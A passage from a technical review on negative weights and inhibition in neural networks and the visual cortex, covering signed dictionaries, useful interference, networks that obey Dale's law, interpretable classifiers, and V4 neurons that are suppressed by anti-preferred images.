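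They trained both kinds of dictionary at three points in each of two language models. At three of the six points, a signed dictionary of half the width reconstructed the activity at least as well as a full-width non-negative one across the whole range they compared. At the other three, it was only slightly worse. Between 4% and 77% of the signed entries were active with both signs often enough to measure.

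The two signs of an entry may not be opposites in meaning, because a dictionary can combine two unrelated features in one entry, as Wieciech and colleagues acknowledge. In a blinded comparison, they could rarely name an opposition between an entry's two sides, and the same was true of the other methods they tested. This supports the case for non-negative features, since unrelated patterns are easier to interpret when kept apart. However, raising or lowering a single signed entry moved the language model's behaviour in opposite directions, which a pair of supposedly opposite non-negative features did not do.

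Both findings are compatible with the toy models, where independent features often end up represented by opposite directions. Moving along one of these directions would strengthen one feature and weaken the other, even though the two are unrelated.

In a convolutional network, the answer may depend on whether one analyses a layer before or after its ReLU. Once the ReLU has split a signed quantity between two channels, its two ends lie in the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are not opposites. Describing (3, 0) with the signed direction (1, −1) also requires some of (1, 1):

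(3, 0) = 1.5 × (1, −1) + 1.5 × (1, 1).

A non-negative dictionary needs only one active feature here, so it fits rectified channels more naturally. But this doesn't show that the two edges are separate detectors in any deeper sense, because the ReLU has already split the axis.

Another test is whether the task requires an axis. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a small network to output the direction from one American city to another. The easiest method is to subtract the cities' coordinates, and the network did represent coordinates. Keeping only the directions that encoded them lowered its accuracy from 98% to 93%, whereas removing only those directions lowered it to 22%. A negative weight in such a calculation is half of a comparison, as the opposite-sign reading claims. For most channels in an image classifier, researchers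 don't know the task well enough to set up this test.

### When interference helps

Prieto and colleagues argue that interference, described so far as an error that a network tolerates or repairs, can also be useful when features tend to occur together. They trained an autoencoder of the kind used in *Toy Models of Superposition* on passages of Wikipedia text. Each input listed which of 10,000 common words occurred in a passage, and the model had to reproduce the list after compressing it into a much smaller layer.

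The model could barely reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input. It did much better in real passages, because the band members' surnames and other related words also excited the output for "Beatles". This helped in 81% of the passages that contained the word. In passages with similar words but no "Beatles", a negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false response.

In another of their examples, the model arranged the months roughly in a circle, with months that often occur together close to each other. "December" has a positive weight to the output for "Christmas", which helps because the two words often appear in the same passage. When a passage contains all twelve months, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancel, so some of the other months must have negative weights to it. These weights keep a list of months from wrongly producing "Christmas".

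It is hard to say whether such a weight is functional or a by-product, because the answer depends on whether we ask about this network or a wider one. The weight exists because the model had to compress its features. As Prieto and colleagues widened the small layer, the months moved towards separate directions that don't interfere. But in the compressed model, the weight carries information about which words occur together and prevents errors on real text. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) makes a related distinction between incidental interference and structural interference, which reflects real relationships in the data.

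Weight decay makes useful interference more likely because it penalizes the sum of the squared weights. That sum must be roughly the number of features if the network stores features in nearly separate directions and filters out the errors. A solution that exploits correlations needs a sum close to only the number of dimensions, which may be far smaller. Both mechanisms can operate in one network. In a model with an 800-dimensional hidden layer, a readout without a ReLU could recover the 522 most frequent words reasonably well, while another 4,073 words needed the ReLU.

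Photographs also contain features that go together, such as sky and aeroplanes or fur and snouts. A sky channel's negative weight to a snout detector could be partly a result of compression and still help the network, because sky and snouts seldom occur at the same place. The evidence for useful interference comes from word lists and small artificial datasets, and Prieto and colleagues have no complete theory of when each mechanism dominates. One could investigate this in vision by training the same convolutional network at several widths and matching its dictionary features across them. Functional suppression should persist as the network grows wider, whereas suppression that comes from compression should fade, even if removing it harms the narrow network.

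## Sign-constrained networks and the visual cortex

In an ordinary convolutional network, "inhibitory" describes a connection, because the same channel usually excites some targets and suppresses others. Neurons that follow Dale's law don't mix signs this way, because each releases the same kind of chemical messenger at all its outgoing connections. In the cortex, the messenger is usually glutamate for excitatory neurons and GABA for inhibitory ones. Biologists have reported exceptions, but where the law holds, "inhibitory" describes the whole neuron, so researchers can directly study what inhibitory neurons detect. Many neurons also fire steadily without a particular stimulus, so experimenters can see suppression as a fall in firing.

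### What Dale's law rules out

Dale's law reduces the number of possible wiring patterns. A unit with ten possible targets can excite, inhibit or ignore each one, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 patterns. If all its connections must share a sign, only 2,047 remain.

The effect on what a network can compute is much smaller. Suppose a channel has a weight of 2 to one target and −3 to another. Two copies with the same inputs can replace it, an excitatory one with the weight of 2 and an inhibitory one with the weight of −3. Copying every input and hidden unit this way turns any ReLU network into one that obeys Dale's law, with at most twice as many units.

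The inhibitory copy detects exactly what the original channel detected, so a fixed sign doesn't guarantee that a unit has a special function, such as ruling out similar patterns. Whether a unit has such a function depends on training.

### Building the law into a network

A common method writes the weights of a layer as

W = QD,

where no entry of Q is negative and D is a diagonal table of signs, with 1 for each excitatory unit and −1 for each inhibitory one. Each column of W holds one unit's outgoing weights, so D gives the whole column one sign. In the worked example z = ReLU(2a − 3b), a would be an excitatory unit and b an inhibitory one. Choosing the signs only at the start isn't enough, because training would soon reverse some of them. As Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, researchers either cancel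 any update that would make an entry of Q negative or compute Q with a function that can't return negative values.

Another method gives each layer separate excitatory and inhibitory populations. The networks in *Inhibitory normalization of error signals improves learning in neural circuits* (2026) have one inhibitory unit for every ten excitatory ones. The inhibitory units receive input from the previous layer's excitatory units, and the network subtracts their activity from the input to the excitatory units in their own layer. A layer with 1,000 excitatory units has only 100 inhibitory ones, too few to copy every excitatory unit. Each inhibitory unit will probably have to suppress many targets, which would fit the traditional view that inhibitory neurons respond to a broad range of patterns.

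The same paper adds a population that divides activity instead of subtracting from it. Dividing responses of 6 and 3 by 3 gives 2 and 1, so both fall but their ratio stays the same. This kind of inhibition controls the overall level of activity and need not be evidence against any particular pattern. According to the paper, the divisive pathway technically breaks Dale's law because some of its initial weights may be negative.

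Abel and Ullman (2026), in *Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint*, build the opposite-sign idea into every hidden unit. They replace each unit with a small circuit that takes two non-negative inputs, x₁ and x₂, and has two outputs:

on = max(x₁ − x₂ − θ, 0),

off = max(x₂ − x₁ − θ, 0),

where θ is a threshold. Each input excites one output and suppresses the other through an inhibitory unit inside the circuit. If x₁ is 5, x₂ is 3 and θ is 0, the "on" output is 2 and the "off" output is 0. All connections between layers are excitatory, so the inhibitory units only carry a signal from one side of a circuit to the other.

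### What constrained networks achieve

Earlier attempts to impose Dale's law often made training slower or less stable and lowered performance, but Abel and Ullman's networks did better than ordinary ones. The table shows average accuracy in per cent. The first three rows are for networks without convolutions, and the last is for a network with five convolutional layers on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

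| Test | Ordinary network | Ordinary network, twice as wide | On-off network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.7 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 87.9 | 88.1 | 88.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 54.1 | 55.5 | 56.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 35.6 | 37.1 | 42.3 |

The on-off network has two outputs for each original unit, so the wider network is the fairer comparison. On Tiny ImageNet, the on-off network was still more accurate, by over five percentage points. Abel and Ullman also designed a learning rule that uses only non-negative signals, but the rule doesn't explain the gain, since standard training of the same architecture gave almost the same accuracy on CIFAR-10.

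The benefit may come mostly from the pairing rather than the fixed signs. Testing a paired network whose weights between layers could take either sign would help settle this. The result also doesn't show that opposite-sign features are natural in ordinary networks. The design gives every "on" output an opposite, but training determines what that opposite is. If x₁ collects evidence for setters and x₂ collects evidence for spaniels, the circuit compares two competing categories.

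Park, Zhang and Choe (2025), in *Incorporating Visual Cortical Lateral Connection Properties into CNN*, used a looser constraint. Their small convolutional network has two pathways that receive the same inputs, and an extra term in the training loss pushes the average weight of one pathway up and the other's down. With the best version of this term, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 50.8% to 53.5%, though the baseline varied by 4.4 points between runs. On a set of natural images, it rose from 79.6% to 81.5%.

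Both pathways read the same channels, so a channel can still excite through one and inhibit through the other, which violates Dale's law. The loss directly rewards separating the signs, so one would expect them to separate even if the separation had no function, though Park and colleagues argue that they would not have.

These image studies provide little evidence about what inhibitory units detect. Park and colleagues show maps of the inhibitory pathway's activity but do not analyse which patterns produce it. Abel and Ullman visualise the opposing output channels, but both are excitatory.

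The clearest evidence comes from a recurrent network by Wang, Yang and colleagues, although it doesn't process photographs. They suspected that fixing each unit's sign before training had held back earlier models, so their network learns the signs during training, and each unit has a single sign at test time. On 20 tasks involving memory and simple decisions, the network matched an ordinary recurrent network and did better than earlier networks that obeyed Dale's law.

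In one task, the network had to choose the stronger of two noisy signals. Wang, Yang and colleagues grouped the units by which signal they preferred. Connections were mostly excitatory within a group and mostly inhibitory between groups. An ordinary network had no such clear structure. Since each unit is either excitatory or inhibitory, the inhibition between groups has to come from inhibitory units that prefer one signal and suppress units that prefer the other.

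This looks like a detector ruling out a rival, but it could also reflect the task's natural axis, the difference between the two signals, and this task can't be used to tell which reading is right. The same analysis of a sign-constrained image classifier would be more informative, because a photograph can contain several rivals that don't lie on one axis.

### Negative weights in interpretable classifiers

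Designers of interpretable classifiers also have to decide how to handle negative weights, because people will read them. A concept-bottleneck model scores an image for named concepts, such as "spots", and then computes each class score as a weighted sum of the concept scores. Some of these models display a negative weight as "NOT spots". Unlike the NOT in Mu and Andreas's formulas, this NOT marks a weight that lowers the class score.

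The display can still be misleading. If the concept score c lies between 0 and 1, then

−2c = 2(1 − c) − 2.

A weight of −2 on "spots" is the same as a weight of 2 on "NOT spots", apart from a constant. On an image without spots, the original weight contributes nothing, but the display may show their absence as adding 2 points to the class. A rare concept is absent from almost every image, so its absence would keep appearing as a reason for the class.

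Prototype networks compare parts of an image with stored examples from the training images. Such a network might classify a dog as a setter because its snout looks like a known setter's snout. In *These Do Not Look Like Those*, Singh and Yow (2021) proposed a prototype network that also uses negative reasoning, where resemblance to examples of other classes counts as evidence against a given class.

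Other designs forbid negative weights. This makes explanations easier to check, since a person can point to a snout in an image but not to a missing feature. It also discourages classification by elimination. A network that recognised horses mainly by the absence of cat and dog features might call a chair a horse. But ruling out classes helps with fine distinctions, as in Hesse and colleagues' example of a Border Collie whose snout is partly hidden. Omitting negative weights from an explanation but keeping them in the model is worse than either choice, because it hides real influences on the decision.

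Forbidding negative weights in the last layer need not reduce accuracy when a softmax follows, because adding the same number to all of a concept's weights doesn't change any prediction. An example with two invented concepts shows how the constraint affects the explanation.

| Concept | Setter | Spaniel | Collie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaniel snout, original weights | −2 | 3 | −2 |
| Spaniel snout, after adding 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
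| Black fur, original weights | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Black fur, after adding 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The shift makes the first concept easier to explain, since a spaniel snout now supports only "spaniel". For black fur, it replaces one reason against setters with a reason for every other class. With 1,000 classes, it would turn a single negative weight into 999 positive ones. Interpretable models usually aim for few non-zero weights, so forbidding negative ones either lengthens the explanation or, if the designer limits its length, may lower accuracy. The shift also doesn't work if the model makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each class, because then the scores themselves matter, not just the differences between them. In hidden layers, the theorem of Wang, Powell and colleagues limits what a network can compute without any negative weights.

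### Images that suppress neurons in V4

V4 is an area of the primate visual cortex whose neurons respond to textures, shapes and colours. It lies between the primary visual cortex (V1) and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), which is important for recognising objects. In *A Tale of Two Tails*, Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026) examined whether V4 neurons have "anti-preferred" images, which lower their firing, as well as preferred ones.

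Gondur and colleagues started with the distribution of each neuron's responses to natural images. The distribution has one long tail if the neuron is silent for most images and fires strongly for a few. It has two tails if some images raise the neuron's firing well above its usual level and others lower it well below. They measured the distribution's asymmetry by its skewness, which is near 0 for a symmetrical distribution and around 2 for the one-tailed distributions they had in mind.

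| Neurons or units | Median skewness |
|---|---|
| V1 neurons | 1.17 |
| V4 neurons (219 neurons) | 0.87 |
| V4 neurons, separate dataset | 0.41 |
| IT neurons | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50, early layer | 0.99 |
| ResNet-50, middle layer | 2.06 |
| ResNet-50, late layer | 4.43 |

Part of the difference arises because the network values are measured after the ReLU. If a unit's pre-activations follow a bell curve centred on zero, the ReLU raises their skewness from 0 to about 1.6. Neurons' firing rates can't go below zero either, but the low skewness in V4 suggests that most images keep these neurons firing well above zero.

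Gondur and colleagues tested in two macaques whether particular images suppress a neuron, since low skewness alone doesn't show this. They used small deep networks, each trained to predict the responses of one V4 neuron. They ran 500,000 natural images through each network and selected the 10 or 12 with the highest predicted responses and the same number with the lowest. In the next recording session, they showed the animals these images and about 750 random ones.

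For the typical neuron, the median response to its preferred images was higher than 98.5% of its responses to random images, while the median response to its anti-preferred images was higher than only 5.5%. The models had therefore predicted which new images would produce responses near the top and bottom of a neuron's range.

Gondur and colleagues also compared the responses with those to a blank grey screen. Preferred images raised firing above the blank-screen level, and anti-preferred images lowered it below that level. So the anti-preferred images suppressed the neuron rather than merely failing to excite it. The blank immediately followed each image, however, so a rebound in firing after a suppressing image could exaggerate this drop.

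Natural anti-preferred images suppressed real V4 neurons more strongly than synthetic images optimised for the same purpose. This is another reason to search for suppressive photographs instead of relying on synthetic images alone.

### Whether the low end has a meaning

A neuron's lowest responses could reflect a mixture of unrelated influences that no one could learn to recognise. To test this, Gondur and colleagues showed people pairs of images and asked which would produce the larger response. They used 10 model V4 neurons, because responses from real ones were too noisy for the task, and 10 units from a middle layer of ResNet-50. Before some tasks, people saw 36 example images, which were all preferred, all anti-preferred or half of each. In every task, they learned after each answer whether it was correct.

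For the V4 models, people did best after seeing both preferred and anti-preferred examples. They did about as well with only one kind as with none. For the ResNet-50 units, adding anti-preferred examples to preferred ones made no clear difference, and people did worse with anti-preferred examples alone. This agrees with the 48-person experiment by Hamblin and colleagues, in which people struggled to predict inhibiting images in later layers.

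The V4 models are also artificial networks, so the contrast isn't simply between brains and artificial networks. Researchers trained these models to reproduce a neuron's low responses as well as its high ones. Hamblin and colleagues argued that training a classifier gives no such reason to shape the values that a ReLU will discard.

Another test by Gondur and colleagues supports this explanation. They predicted V4 responses from weighted sums of ResNet-50 activity. Activity after the ReLU gave better predictions than activity before it, even though the ReLU removes information, and keeping only the negative values gave the worst predictions. But predictions from the pre-ReLU activity improved significantly when they mixed its channels into new combinations before applying a ReLU. The network seems to contain the features that suppress V4 neurons, but it doesn't represent them as low values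 of the channels whose high values excite those neurons.

Gondur and colleagues then asked whether a neuron's preferred image predicts its anti-preferred image, the one that drives it least. In a simulated set of V1 neurons that prefer edges at different angles, the least effective edge is always at right angles to the preferred one, so neurons with similar preferred images have similar anti-preferred ones. In contrast, V4 models with similar preferred images usually had different anti-preferred images, and the overlap was about as small as after random shuffling.

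This is evidence against the idea that every V4 neuron measures a natural axis, such as light to dark. One can still describe a neuron's firing as a single axis from suppression to excitation, but the features at the two ends appear to be unrelated. Gondur and colleagues caution that a sample larger than their 219 model neurons might reveal a relationship.

Anti-preferred images also helped the researchers learn a neuron's overall behaviour. They trained new networks to imitate the V4 models from fewer than 5,000 images. Training on preferred and anti-preferred images together worked better than training on random images, while training on either kind alone worked worse. But combining the two also helped with rectified ResNet-50 units. A network that imitates a dog detector has to learn what isn't a dog, even if those images only fail to excite the detector. The usefulness of low-response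 images is therefore not in itself evidence of suppression.

To find out what low responses contribute to object recognition, Gondur and colleagues trained a classifier on the V4 models' responses. When they kept only the responses above a threshold, they needed about 2.5 times as many model neurons to reach the same accuracy, compared with 1.6 times as many for ResNet-50 pre-activations. They conclude that anti-preferred features effectively double what a population can represent. Cutting off the lower part of any graded response discards information, so the comparison with ResNet-50 is more informative than the V4 result alone.

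### Dual-feature selectivity in mice and macaques

Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, reached a similar conclusion using V1 and V4 in macaques and three visual areas in mice. They trained networks called digital twins to predict how individual neurons respond to images. According to the study's project page, for the V4 neurons they created images that maximised or minimised the predicted response and also searched more than a million ImageNet photographs. They then tested the models' predictions in both species.

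Many neurons had elevated baseline activity, which one set of features increased and another decreased. A feature that strongly excited one neuron often suppressed another. Franke and colleagues propose that the neurons in each area draw their exciting and suppressing features from a shared set. This fits the finding by Gondur and colleagues that preferred and anti-preferred V4 images have similar visual properties on average, even though knowing a neuron's preferred images doesn't reveal its anti-preferred ones, or vice versa. The proposed arrangement also resembles a convolutional network in which ordinary detectors have positive weights to some targets and negative weights to others.

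In the reviews that eLife published with the study, one reviewer called it comprehensive and convincing, and another was more doubtful about V4. Only about half of the V4 models met the researchers' standard for reliable predictions, compared with 84% in V1. Franke and colleagues attributed this to the greater complexity of V4 and to missing context, such as what surrounds an image and which images came before it. They analysed only the reliable models, which keeps poor predictions from distorting the results but leaves open whether the excluded V4 neurons behave the same way.

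The doubtful reviewer also asked what the suppressing features are. Simple cells in V1 are known to be suppressed by their preferred pattern when its light and dark parts are swapped. Franke and colleagues replied that they had found suppression that also involved changes in orientation, texture and fineness of detail. This describes the patterns more fully but doesn't explain which circuits produce the suppression. The reviewer pointed out that earlier work had found selective suppression and questioned whether the new term was a major advance. Franke and colleagues added a reference to that work and presented their contribution as a broader principle about shared features.

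They also softened a claim about contrast. They had given the images equal overall contrast, but a neuron that responds nonlinearly may still be more sensitive to some patterns than to others. When the second reviewer questioned their skewness cut-off of 2.0, they replied that they had chosen it for convenience and that neurons vary continuously. They said the revision added no new analyses, so the replies only clarify the claims.

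### Clearing the background

In the other half of their study, Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce generated images that strongly excited neurons in monkeys' V1, V4 and IT, then fitted linear models that predicted each neuron's responses from channels in a classifier. As in the classifier, removing a model's positive weights changed the generated images more than removing its negative ones, and the channels with mostly negative outgoing weights had the more dispersed features.

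These weights show how the model makes its predictions and don't necessarily correspond to connections in the brain. A linear model can give a channel a negative weight because it shares irrelevant variation with another input, as in the earlier noise example. The neuron may therefore receive no inhibition from anything resembling a channel with a negative weight.

A separate experiment gives more direct evidence. When Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce cleared the background around a neuron's preferred feature, the neuron responded more strongly. The background had been lowering the response, as one would expect if background detectors inhibit neurons that respond to objects. They say the rise is likely due to less inhibition.

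The same rise could occur without a neuron that detects backgrounds and directly inhibits the recorded cell. The introduction to *Figure-ground responsive fields of monkey V4 neurons estimated from natural image patches* describes earlier evidence that V1 and V4 use distinct processes to enhance figures and suppress backgrounds. In *Modulatory feedback determines attentional object segmentation*, a model of the visual system uses feedback from later stages to reproduce stronger responses to figures than to backgrounds. Removing the background might make the object easier to separate and so increase that feedback. Division by overall activity could also explain the rise, since removing the background leaves less activity to divide by.

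### From a suppressed response to its source

The recordings show suppression in a way that the output of many ReLU units can't. In a simple model of a neuron, the firing rate is

r = max(0, r₀ + e − s),

where r₀ is the baseline, e is excitation and s is suppression. The table compares an invented neuron that has a baseline of 20 spikes per second with a ReLU unit that has a baseline of zero.

| Image | Excitation | Suppression | Neuron with baseline 20 | ReLU unit with baseline 0 |
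|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Preferred | 30 | 0 | 50 | 30 |
| Anti-preferred | 0 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Both patterns | 15 | 15 | 20 | 0 |

The neuron's output differs between the anti-preferred image and the blank one, so later neurons can use that difference. The ReLU unit outputs zero for both. A ReLU unit with a positive bias would behave like the neuron, so the neuron's advantage comes from its baseline rather than from biology. Even with a high baseline, the neuron's output doesn't distinguish the last image from the blank one, because the last image excites and suppresses the neuron equally and leaves its firing at 20.

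A suppressed response also doesn't show which cell caused it. Suppose part of the recorded neuron's baseline firing comes from an excitatory neuron that normally fires at 10 spikes per second. If an image lowers that neuron's rate to 2, the recorded neuron receives less input and fires less, even though no inhibitory cell has acted on it directly. Gondur and colleagues suggest that V4 neurons may combine excitatory and inhibitory inputs that each have one-tailed responses, or that some of the computation may happen within the neuron's dendrites, the branches that receive its inputs.

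Researchers can trace a low pre-activation in a convolutional network to the channels and weights that caused it, but in the cortex they would need to identify the inhibitory neurons connected to the recorded cell and silence them while the animal views different images. Silencing them might raise the cell's firing on every image, much as setting a negative weight to zero can raise a unit's average input. A larger rise for anti-preferred images than for a blank screen would indicate a pattern-specific effect.
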